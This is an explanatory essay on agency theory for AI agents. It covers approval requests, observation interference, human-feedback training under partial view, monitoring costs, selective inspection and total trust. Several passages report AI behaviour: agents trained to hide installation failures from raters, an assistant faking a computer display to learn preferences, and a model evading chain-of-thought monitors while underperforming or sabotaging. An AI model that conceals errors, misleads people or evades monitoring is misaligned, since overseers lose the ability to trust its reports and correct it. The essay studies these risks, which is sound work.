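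That experiment used a grid of 120 squares. The agent learned an efficient route to a goal, and the experimenters then put lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. Over 5,000 rounds of training, the agent and the simulated human learned separately from the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50 percent to 28 percent.

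A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which a software agent has to follow incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the machine and the human. After training, the machine asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw in 99.8 and 2.7 percent respectively. The players therefore reached the good equilibrium, but under favourable conditions. The simulation guaranteed a safe next step whenever the machine asked and the human oversaw, whereas a real supervisor may look at a request and still miss the problem.

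### The warehouse robot

Both players in *The Oversight Game* know what state they are in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same four choices and the shared reward but gives each player private information. The machine knows how good its proposal is, and the human knows how much she values each outcome.

In Tong's example, a robot arm in a warehouse proposes to grab an item from a top shelf with a fast, long reach. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp would probably topple the stack. The operator on the floor cannot see the bracket or read the sensors. The possible outcomes are:

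| Outcome | Probability if hazardous | Probability if safe | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 0.70 | 0 | −1,000 |
| The item drops | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| A normal pick | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A pick 30 percent faster | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| A faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

A hazardous grasp is therefore worth −700 − 140 = −840 on average, and a safe one is worth 400 + 30 = 430. Before the robot acts, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so letting the robot proceed is worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49 to her. Stopping it is worth 0, so she lets it proceed.

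Suppose she would also trust the robot if it asked, because she infers nothing from a request. Asking would cost 100 and change nothing, increasing the loss from 840 to 940. The robot therefore carries out a grasp that it knows to be hazardous without asking.

Now suppose both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot is not sure that she will. It gives a probability of 0.5 to her being the kind of operator described here, and otherwise she would be content with the grasp even if it were hazardous. When there is a hazard, asking therefore saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and costs 100. Hazards arise 30 percent of the time, so the average gain over never asking is

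0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96.

This is the best the two can do together. A decision-maker who knew both the state of the bracket and the operator's values would gain 0.30 × 420 = 126 over a robot that never asks. If the operator ignores requests, the whole 126 is residual loss. If she understands them, the residual loss is zero, and the only agency cost is the 30 that requests cost on average.

### Where the harm is avoidable

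Tong gives two thresholds for this failure. Asking is worthwhile for the pair if the probability that the operator would object to the hazard is above 100/840, or about 0.12. But an operator who infers nothing from requests will step in only if she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Avoidable harm lies between these thresholds, where the robot knows of a danger and a warning could prevent it, but the operator's prior estimate of the hazard is too low for her to act on the warning. Her estimate of 0.30 is just inside this range.

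If she understands requests, her prior belief no longer affects whether the robot should ask. She hears from it only when there is a hazard, so she compares −840 with 0, however rare hazards are. Their rarity affects only the average gain from asking. If 1 grasp in 100 is hazardous, trusting the robot is worth 417 to her, and understood requests still add 3.2 per grasp. If 40 in 100 are hazardous, trusting it is worth −78. She would then stop the robot whenever it asked, even if she inferred nothing from the request, so the robot would warn her. In this model, a generally safe robot is therefore more likely than a dangerous one to have its warnings ignored.

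The robot receives the same reward as the operator, so its motives are not at fault. It is unsure what she values, but even if it were certain that she would object to the hazard, it would gain nothing by making a request that she ignored. The two fail because she does not take its request as evidence. Tong suggests that she may not know the robot's rule for asking, or that the interface may present a warning as if it were routine.

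A more thoughtful operator could infer that a request means there is a hazard. Asking costs 100, and when the grasp is safe, a request can only waste that money or stop a useful grasp, so a robot that shares her objectives and knows the state of the bracket would ask only about a hazard. The failure occurs only if she misses this inference, and the experiments that Garber and colleagues cite suggest that people often reason only a step or two ahead. In practice the inference is also less reliable, because a machine may ask for other reasons, such as a company rule or uncertainty about what she wants.

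### Learning over repeated rounds

An operator who ignores requests can still learn from what the robot does. Tong assumes that chance determines at the start whether the robot's proposals are hazardous, and that this never changes. In the warehouse, a single hazardous grasp is enough to change the operator's mind. If the stack topples or the item drops, which happens nine times in ten, she knows that there is a hazard. Even a normal pick, which is twice as likely with a hazard as without one, raises her estimate from 0.30 to 0.46, above the threshold. But she learns this only after a grasp with an expected loss of 840.

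Learning takes longer if the outcomes are less revealing. Let L be the distance between her starting belief and the threshold, measured in log-odds. Let η be the average amount by which each outcome of a hazardous grasp moves her belief towards the truth on the same scale, and M the most that one outcome can move it. Tong proves that the expected number of grasps before she crosses the threshold lies between L/η and (L + M)/η. As an invented example, suppose she starts at 0.10 and her only evidence is an alarm that sounds after 20 percent of hazardous grasps and 10 percent of safe ones. She would need, on average, between about 34 and 50 hazardous grasps to cross the threshold of 0.34.

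This kind of learning also requires the hazard to persist. If one rack has a broken bracket and the next does not, she learns only about the first rack when a stack topples, and she may be just as trusting at the next.

The robot could speed things up by asking, even though she will ignore its first request. Tong analyses an operator who takes a request into account one round late. The robot loses 100 now on a warning that has no immediate effect, but from the next round on she knows about the hazard and stops each grasp. Asking is better than never asking if the probability that she objects to the hazard is above 0.12/γ. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.13, well below the robot's estimate of 0.5.

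But this result assumes much of what the pair lacked. The operator can infer a hazard only if she already knows that the robot asks only when there is one. She responds late, but she understands the signal perfectly. The result shows that a good code can still work when the response is delayed, but it doesn't explain how she would learn the code.

Tong proves the thresholds of 0.12 and 0.34, and the gain of 96, only for a single round in which the operator can do nothing but approve or stop the action and her values give her no information about the hazard. A request that the operator will ignore can be worth sending only if there are later rounds, because it may change what she does in them. The best policy over many rounds, which would combine warnings with learning from outcomes, is unknown. So is the best policy when one action changes the situation for the next, as toppling a stack would.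 The theorems in *The Oversight Game* cover many steps with lasting consequences, but neither player in that game has private information.

### Designing approval requests

In the warehouse example, the rule for asking matters as much as the operator's willingness to listen. The same figures give these average results:

| When the robot asks | What the operator does | Gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|
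| Before every grasp | Trusts it, because the request tells her nothing | −100 |
| Only when there is a hazard, but she does not know this | Trusts it | −30 |
| Only when there is a hazard, and she knows this | Stops it if she objects to the hazard | +96 |

Sending a request before every grasp does worst here, although it might look like the safest rule. The operator gets requests at the same rate for sound shelves as for broken ones, so she has no reason to treat any of them as a warning.

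Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual commands but reject 39 percent of plans. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A study with 1,053 paid testers measured carelessness more directly. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

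Anthropic published these figures in support of replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The decline within sessions also looks more like fatigue or habit than like the reasoning of Tong's operator, who never tires. Either would be a reason to make fewer requests. A machine also has less reason to ask when people rarely pay attention. If the warehouse operator heeded only 13.6 percent of warnings, a warning about a real hazard would save an average of about 57 (0.136 × 420) but cost 100. The robot would have reason to warn her only if she heeded at least 24 percent of warnings.

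Tong recommends designing the interface so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. People need to know what triggers a request, and a warning about danger should look different from a routine question about taste, because otherwise the questions make the warnings less informative. A request can also carry more than the single bit of information it carries in the model. For example, "The left bracket has collapsed" gives the operator something to check, and she can act on it even if she doesn't know the robot's rule for asking.

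This advice partly conflicts with the idea of asking about small steps. A single command is easier to judge than a plan, but people who receive a stream of such requests learn to approve them. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at larger and rarer decisions, though they may be rejecting plans out of preference rather than because they spotted a danger. A machine that asks rarely also decides for itself what deserves attention, which suits an agent that shares its principal's objectives but is a poor safeguard against one that may not.

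## When the principal cannot see what the agent does

A machine agent may take hundreds of steps between requests for approval, and its principal sees few of them. In the classical theory, this matters because the agent would prefer to do something other than what the principal wants. An agent that shares its principal's objectives works just as well unobserved, and the proof that it cannot cause agency costs holds even if the principal sees none of its actions.

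Hidden action can still cause losses because it undermines the assumptions of that proof. One assumption is that the principal need not act herself, but her best move often depends on what the agent has done. Another is that the agent's objectives are already fixed, but engineers often train agents on people's reactions to the agents' work, and people can react only to what they see. Finally, the principal can safely skip checking only if she knows that the agent shares her objectives, and an agent that doesn't share them may look the same from outside.

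### Acting on what the agent did

In a partially observable assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward but see different things, and a hidden action can mislead the human about what to do next. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not, while skipping it is worth 0.

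With the log off, running the experiment is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 on average, so the principal skips it. If the assistant turns the log on before installing, she runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant does the same installation work either way, but leaving the log off causes a residual loss of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns the log on in the optimal pair of policies, even though the log will show a failure half the time.

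This suggests that an assistant with shared objectives would always show the human as much as it could. Emmons and colleagues call doing otherwise observation interference, and they prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to do it. An action interferes if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal (one from which the original signal could be reproduced by adding noise). An assistant that only has time to either fix a fault or report it does not interfere by fixing it, because the two actions have different effects on the world.

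### Why a faithful assistant may withhold information

When the assistant has private information, every optimal pair of policies may include some interference. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which ones are compatible. It cannot send her a message, but it can leave versions off the list. She picks one, and both receive 1 if it works and 0 if it does not.

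If the full list has five versions and two are compatible, for example, a random pick works 40 percent of the time. If the assistant leaves off the three incompatible ones, any pick works. Each omission counts as interference, because someone with the full list could have crossed out the same entries. The human can take the list at face value and still choose well without knowing why it is short.

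The result seems to conflict with the rule that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, and with the extension of that rule to players who share objectives. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by applying the definition to the assistant's whole policy. The human learns nothing from a missing entry if, for all she knows, the assistant omits versions at random. If she knows that it omits exactly the incompatible ones, she can learn from the short list which versions work, and she could not learn that from the full list with noise added. The assistant interferes with what she sees on this occasion, but its policy does not leave her less informed.

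Under this broader definition, an optimal pair of policies never requires interference, because the human could always add the noise herself. The definition also covers an assistant's omissions. An assistant that knows a door is locked and walks past it interferes, because trying the handle in front of her would have shown her that the door was locked without changing it.

An assistant that could tell the human everything it knew would not need to shorten the list. But messages take time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

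An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose between the two kinds of computer for her. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which maker she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics computer, her choice will reveal the preference that matters more.

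Suppose the right maker is worth 1 and the right kind of computer is worth 10. With the false display, she gets the wrong maker half the time and loses 0.5 on average. But the assistant later chooses the right kind of computer instead of guessing, which gains 5.

This policy leaves her less informed. It can still be the assistant's best response because she picks the computer she likes best without considering what her choice tells the assistant. In principle, the two could agree that picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips", but Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. The incentive disappears if the human and the assistant can tell each other what they know. The example also leaves out how she would react if she discovered the false display. If she stopped trusting the assistant's lists, the loss could easily outweigh a gain of 4.5.

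A third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary showing only which setting is better. Suppose also that she errs like the human in the Off-Switch Game, with β equal to 1, and so makes fewer mistakes when she expects a larger difference in value.

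With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, which is worth 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the difference is 7, but she errs 27 percent of the time when it is 1, and the average falls to 3.86. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. The gain is small and depends on the assumption that people become careless when they know little is at stake. The calculation does not include the manual's length, which is probably the better reason to prefer a summary in practice.

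Emmons and colleagues do not call any of this deception. If the human knows the assistant's policy, interference can make her less certain, but her probabilities are still correct on average. A real user rarely knows the policy, so she may form false beliefs even if the assistant meant to help.

### The price of hiding an option

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding something from the human can destroy useful information. Each of five products has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and hides a fixed number of products from her. She picks from the rest by the first attribute, with varying amounts of error. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any value it cannot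 see as 0.5.

Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the assistant saw two scores and the human chose almost at random, it was best for the assistant to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more accurate, hiding too many products became harmful. The assistant had no reason to hide products when it saw no scores, and had more reason to hide them as it saw more scores.

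For a human who never errs, the average payoffs follow by arithmetic:

| Products hidden | Payoff if the assistant sees no scores | Payoff if the assistant sees all five scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A decision-maker who saw both attributes of every product would get 1.48. Measured against that benchmark, the residual loss falls from about 0.14 to 0.06 when the assistant sees all five scores and hides two or three products.

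These trials used a formula to represent the human and gave the assistant the same payoff. A real user who notices that something is missing cannot tell from that alone whether the assistant left it out for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could have assistants disclose any interference and let users override it.

### Feedback from a partial view

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and further training steers the model towards high-reward outputs. If the raters saw everything and erred only in the way the standard model of their choices assumes, enough comparisons would determine which policy is best.

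Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the raters see only part of what the agent did. A rater then judges each output by the value she expects, given what she saw. Standard training treats that judgement as the true value, so it produces the policy that looks best to her. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

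If training replaces the best policy with a worse one that looks better, the equation implies that the new policy does at least one of two things. It may increase the overestimate, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or it may reduce the underestimate at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification. Their theorem applies when the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees.

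One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The rater sees only the log. Suppose, using invented figures, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 6, a reported failure −4, a concealed failure −5 (because nobody repairs it), and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agent concealed a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −1.

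| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Report failures | 1 | 1 |
| Conceal failures | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the rater's comparisons would teach this agent to conceal failures, unless she were more suspicious. If she believed that more than 80 percent of silent logs concealed a failure, she would prefer a reported failure to silence. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of the example, and the agents' behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

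Too much suspicion causes overjustification. In a companion example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the rater suspects that a blank log means the agent skipped the job. Training then favours a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

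The optimal assistant in the assistance game turned on a log, but training on human feedback can produce an agent that keeps errors out of the log. They behave differently because the assistant maximises what the human actually gets, while feedback training rewards the agent for her impression of what she gets. Developers may intend to give the agent her objectives, but they give it slightly different ones because she cannot see everything it does. Hidden action can therefore create a conflict of objectives as well as hide one.

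Lang and colleagues prove that developers may not be able to correct for the rater's limited view, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how she interprets what she sees. In the installation example, a success looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value she puts on the two kinds of success, and training could still favour suppression.

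Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings. Standard training never found the best policy, and corrected training found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was theoretically insufficient to identify the best policy, and they attributed the success to luck. The rater was artificial, and the algorithm was given her exact beliefs. When the feedback is sufficient, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors, which is encouraging because nobody knows a real rater's beliefs precisely.

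Later experiments found the problem in language models. Emmons and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people. According to Lang and colleagues, the evidence includes cases in which the raters were merely short of time. Having too little time to read everything puts a rater in much the same position as being unable to see it all.

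### Monitoring an agent that is probably faithful

An agent that shares its principal's objectives and does nothing wrong may still be expensive to employ, because the principal cannot be sure that it shares them. Suppose, to invent some figures, that she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it does. If it does not, it will do damage worth 100 on the next job. She can pay 3 to monitor the job, which gives her an 80 percent chance of catching any damage in time.

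- Without monitoring, she expects to lose 0.05 × 100 = 5.
- With monitoring, she spends 3 and expects to lose 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, a total of 4.

She therefore pays for monitoring, although the agent is probably faithful. If it is, the 3 prevents no damage, but she was still right to spend it, given what she knew. Monitoring is worthwhile when

(chance that the agent is unfaithful) × (detection rate) × (damage) > cost of monitoring.

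Here the chance has to be above 3/80, or 3.75 percent, so she would stop monitoring only if she were more than 96.25 percent confident in the agent. False alarms reduce the benefit of monitoring. If it also flagged 10 percent of a faithful agent's jobs, and each false alarm caused a delay worth 10, her expected total would be 4.95, and about 70 percent of the alarms would be false.

A clean record lets her stop checking, but how soon depends on how often an unfaithful agent does damage. If it does damage on every job, a single clean check cuts her estimate that it is unfaithful from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and she can stop. If it instead does damage worth 1,000 on one job in ten, at random, her expected loss is the same, but a clean check lowers her estimate only to 4.6 percent, and she needs four in a row to get below 3.75 percent. If the damage is worth 10,000 and occurs on one job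 in a hundred, she needs 38 clean checks. The possibility of rare, severe damage therefore keeps monitoring costs high for longer, even when the agent is faithful.

A faithful agent shares the principal's losses, including what she spends on monitoring, so it has a reason to make its work easy to check. If clear records cut the cost of monitoring from 3 to 1, her expected total cost falls from 4 to 2. The records are useful because she can check them. The agent's willingness to keep them proves little about its faithfulness, since an unfaithful agent may also keep tidy records to look faithful.

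### Inspecting only some of the work

A principal can save money by inspecting only the work that looks suspicious. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that allow this. The agent is a company that sells the output of language models. It has interests of its own and could secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer first gets a free, rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer. She can then pay for a closer inspection, for instance by a human expert. The contract states in advance which signals will lead her to inspect and what she will pay for each result.

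Inspection can cost as much as the two sides would gain from the transaction. In one example, the good model costs the company 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer. The bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the free signal is the same for both. Inspection costs 1 and reveals which model the company used. If the customer could trust the company, they would gain 1 between them. But to be sure of getting the good model, she must pay the company 1 and spend another 1 on inspection, which leaves her with nothing.

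In theory, she could avoid most of this loss by inspecting at random. If she inspected one job in ten and paid 10 for a good result, the company would still expect to receive 1 for using the good model, and she would keep 0.9. If she inspected one job in a hundred and paid 100, she would keep 0.99. No contract is best, because she can always keep more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment.

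Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and study two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. Under the first, the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection. Under the second, she cannot pay more after an inspection than she would have paid without it. In both cases, random inspection still sometimes helps her and never hurts her.

Finding the best contract is computationally easy if the company has only a few models to choose from, or if the rough signal and the closer inspection are independent. In general, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard. On datasets of questions and programming tasks, contracts with selective inspection did better than non-adaptive ones.

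Payment can motivate the company that runs a machine but not the machine itself. Selective inspection is still useful without payment. Suppose the monitoring example also has a free signal that flags 90 percent of an unfaithful agent's jobs and 10 percent of a faithful agent's. If the principal pays for monitoring only when she sees a flag, she monitors 14 percent of jobs, at an average cost of 0.42. She misses damage with probability 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.014, which costs 1.40 on average. Her total is 1.82, less than half of the 4 she would lose by monitoring every job.

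The saving depends on the quality of the free signal. If it flagged only half of an unfaithful agent's jobs, the total would rise to 3.36. If it flagged an unfaithful agent's jobs no more often than a faithful agent's, the total would be 4.90, and she would do better to go back to monitoring everything.

### Why the usual remedies may fail

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the standard remedies for agency problems, may all fail with AI agents. A machine may not care about fines, prison or disgrace. If engineers made it value its own freedom, it would have a reason to resist being shut down. Dismissing an agent by switching it off may also cause large losses if it runs something important.

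AI agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, also have no clear standard for judging each decision. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that it is circular to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform people. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same faults as the agents they check, and a failure would do more harm if people had come to rely on them. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, someone still has to act on it.

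A faithful agent needs no incentives or penalties, so their failure matters only because the principal cannot be sure her agent is faithful. Without them, she depends more on monitoring. The law can still influence the companies that build and sell agents, because those companies care about money and reputation.

Kolt also describes ways machines are easier to observe than people. Software can keep a detailed record of everything it does. Its developers know how they built it and what data they trained it on, and they can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. They can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it makes a decision. But this reasoning may run to thousands of words for a single action, and it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

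### How observable agents are now

Researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought. It can serve as the first signal in selective inspection, because a second model can scan it with little effort and pass suspicious cases to a person. The chain of thought has become less informative in OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests it avoided detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage.

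OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which the testers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. However, the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to passages from the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The passages say that OpenAI tested the model both with and without pressure to evade monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. The LessWrong commentary predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably no longer be good enough for the purpose OpenAI uses it for.

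OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. For a principal, poorer visibility can cancel out the benefit of better behaviour. In the example of selective inspection, suppose the chance that the agent is unfaithful falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the share of an unfaithful agent's jobs that the free signal flags falls from 90 to 50 percent. Her expected total is then 1.83, almost exactly what it was before. These figures are not estimates for Astra. A drop in flags is also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the monitors have become less able to recognise bad behaviour.

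OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, and it describes the computing cost as significant. This is a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and OpenAI pays it even when Astra does exactly what the customer wants.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes some researchers' alarm at Astra's reported use of looped transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They worried most that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

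An agent's work can also go unobserved because people lack time to look at it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

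Reviewers could inspect every line of this code, but the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before.

The repair rate may have held steady because the lost scrutiny had been unnecessary, or because the automated reviewers were catching the errors. Some faults may also not have come to light yet, since a team can only repair the faults it notices. The study covered a single company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its engineers' use of it, so other firms may have had a different experience. Here, too, the company handed much of the monitoring to software, and its managers need some way to judge whether the automated reviewers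 are catching errors.

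## Shared objectives with different beliefs and abilities

An automated code reviewer may share its company's objectives exactly and still approve a faulty change because it underestimates the chance of a fault. The claim that a shared utility function removes agency costs assumes that the principal and agent also share beliefs. If their beliefs differ, they can make different choices even with the same objectives.

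Suppose a project gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 15 if it fails, and that success and failure are equally likely. Launching it is worth (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5 on average, so the principal would decline. Her agent has the same objective, but it assigns an 80 percent chance of success to every project it sees. It calculates an average gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 and launches the project, so she loses 2.5 on average.

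Incentives would not help, because the agent already believes it is doing what is best for her, and a share of the profits would only give it another reason to launch. She could overrule it, but she should do so only if her own probabilities are better. If 80 percent were right, she would forgo 5 on each project by holding back. She cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the agent is too optimistic or she is too pessimistic.

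### Total trust

What would the principal have to believe about an agent with her payoffs before she should let it make every decision? The philosophers Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues gave an exact answer in *Deference Done Better* (2021). She must totally trust it, which means that for every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E[ X | the agent expects X to be at least t ] ≥ t.

The outer expectation is the principal's, so the condition means that if she learned only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t. The theorem states that she should prefer to hand over every possible decision if and only if this condition holds.

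For one half of the proof, suppose the condition fails, so that for some X and t, the principal would still expect X to be worth less than t after learning that the agent expects it to be worth at least t. If the agent has to choose between X and a guaranteed sum just below t, it takes X whenever it expects at least t. But the principal then expects less from X than from the guaranteed sum, so she would do better to take the sum herself. The other half takes more work but uses the same idea. If delegation does worse than some fixed option, there must be a quantity on which her trust in the agent fails.

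The overconfident agent fails the test because it always expects 5 from the project. The principal therefore learns nothing from its estimate and still expects −2.5.

A principal can totally trust an agent without copying its probabilities. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, the principal thinks two possibilities equally likely. If the first is true, the agent is 90 percent confident of it, and if the second is true, the agent is 80 percent confident of that. The agent therefore always picks correctly when offered a bet that pays 1 for the right possibility and −1 for the wrong one. The principal should delegate the bet, since she can expect only 0 by choosing for herself. But if she learned that the agent was 90 percent confident of the first possibility, she would be certain of it, because the agent has that opinion only when the first possibility is true. An older, stricter principle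 called Reflection would require her to adopt the 90 percent exactly, so it cannot explain why she should defer to this agent.

Trusting the agent's probabilities is not enough either. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states, in which a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13. The principal gives the states probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent, so she expects the gamble to lose 0.26. If she learned that the agent thought any event at least, say, 70 percent likely, she would think so too, and the same is true of its conditional probabilities. Yet in all three states the agent expects to gain from the gamble, so it always accepts. Small differences that do not matter for any single event can add up when a decision depends on several events with different stakes. Total trust rules this out because it covers estimates of every quantity, including payoffs.

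### An overconfident agent worth trusting

*Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a weather forecaster called Alice, who is somewhat overconfident when she gives a 75 percent forecast. As *Local Trust* explains, someone who knows less about the weather should still let her decide, whatever the payoffs depending on it. This sounds wrong, but an invented agent for assessing projects shows how it can happen. The agent gives one of four forecasts, each equally often:

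| Forecast chance of success | Actual rate of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 2% |

The agent is overconfident when it gives a project a 75 percent chance of success. But its highest forecasts are too low, so 84 percent of all the projects to which it gives at least a 75 percent chance succeed. The condition for total trust therefore holds at that level. It also holds at the other levels, at least for decisions that depend only on whether the project succeeds.

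A project that gains 7 or loses 18 is worth launching only if its chance of success is above 72 percent. Without a forecast, the principal puts the chance at 50 percent and declines. The agent launches after the two higher forecasts, gaining 6.5 on average after a forecast of 90 percent and losing 0.5 on average after one of 75 percent, so delegation is worth (6.5 − 0.5)/4 = 1.5 per project.

The principal could do slightly better if the agent told her its forecast instead. She would treat a forecast of 75 percent as 70 percent and launch only after a forecast of 90 percent, for an average of 1.625. *Local Trust* points out that a person can sometimes improve on an expert's judgement by combining it with her own, even when the expert is better informed about everything. So total trust guarantees that delegation is at least as good as deciding alone, but not that it reaches the pooled-information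 benchmark. In this example the residual loss is 0.125.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

People rarely trust anyone on every question. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) that whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which decisions and options are available to it. For example, an automated negotiator may be able to make deals its principal would never have encountered.

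Herrmann and colleagues consider an agent that knows its own beliefs and values, and whose values may differ from the principal's. They show that the principal should delegate every decision only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and values. This condition is very demanding because the result assumes a rich range of possible acts. If the two disagree about anything, a rich enough range will include a decision that depends on that disagreement.

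Narrowing the range of decisions an agent makes can prevent losses from disagreement. The traveller who valued an ordinary trip at 50 and her agent, who valued it at 70, disagreed about giving up a certain ordinary trip for a chance of a splendid one only when that chance was between 50 and 70 percent. The agent can therefore decide for her without any loss if every gamble on offer has at least a 90 percent chance of success, but if it decides everything, it will sooner or later meet a gamble on which they disagree.

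Herrmann and colleagues give a similar example about beliefs. The principal thinks there is an even chance of rain. The agent, who shares her values, will put the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks the agent is much too cautious. If it reports 60 percent, she will be sure of rain, and if it reports 40, she will be sure of no rain. Someone will offer a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and −x if it does not, and she does not yet know x. She should delegate the decision because, whatever x is, the agent never does worse than she would alone. But if x is 0.9, the agent will refuse the bet even when its forecast is 60 percent, whereas she would accept if she heard that forecast. Half the time, the agent therefore forgoes a gain of 0.1 that she would consider certain, which makes the residual loss 0.05.

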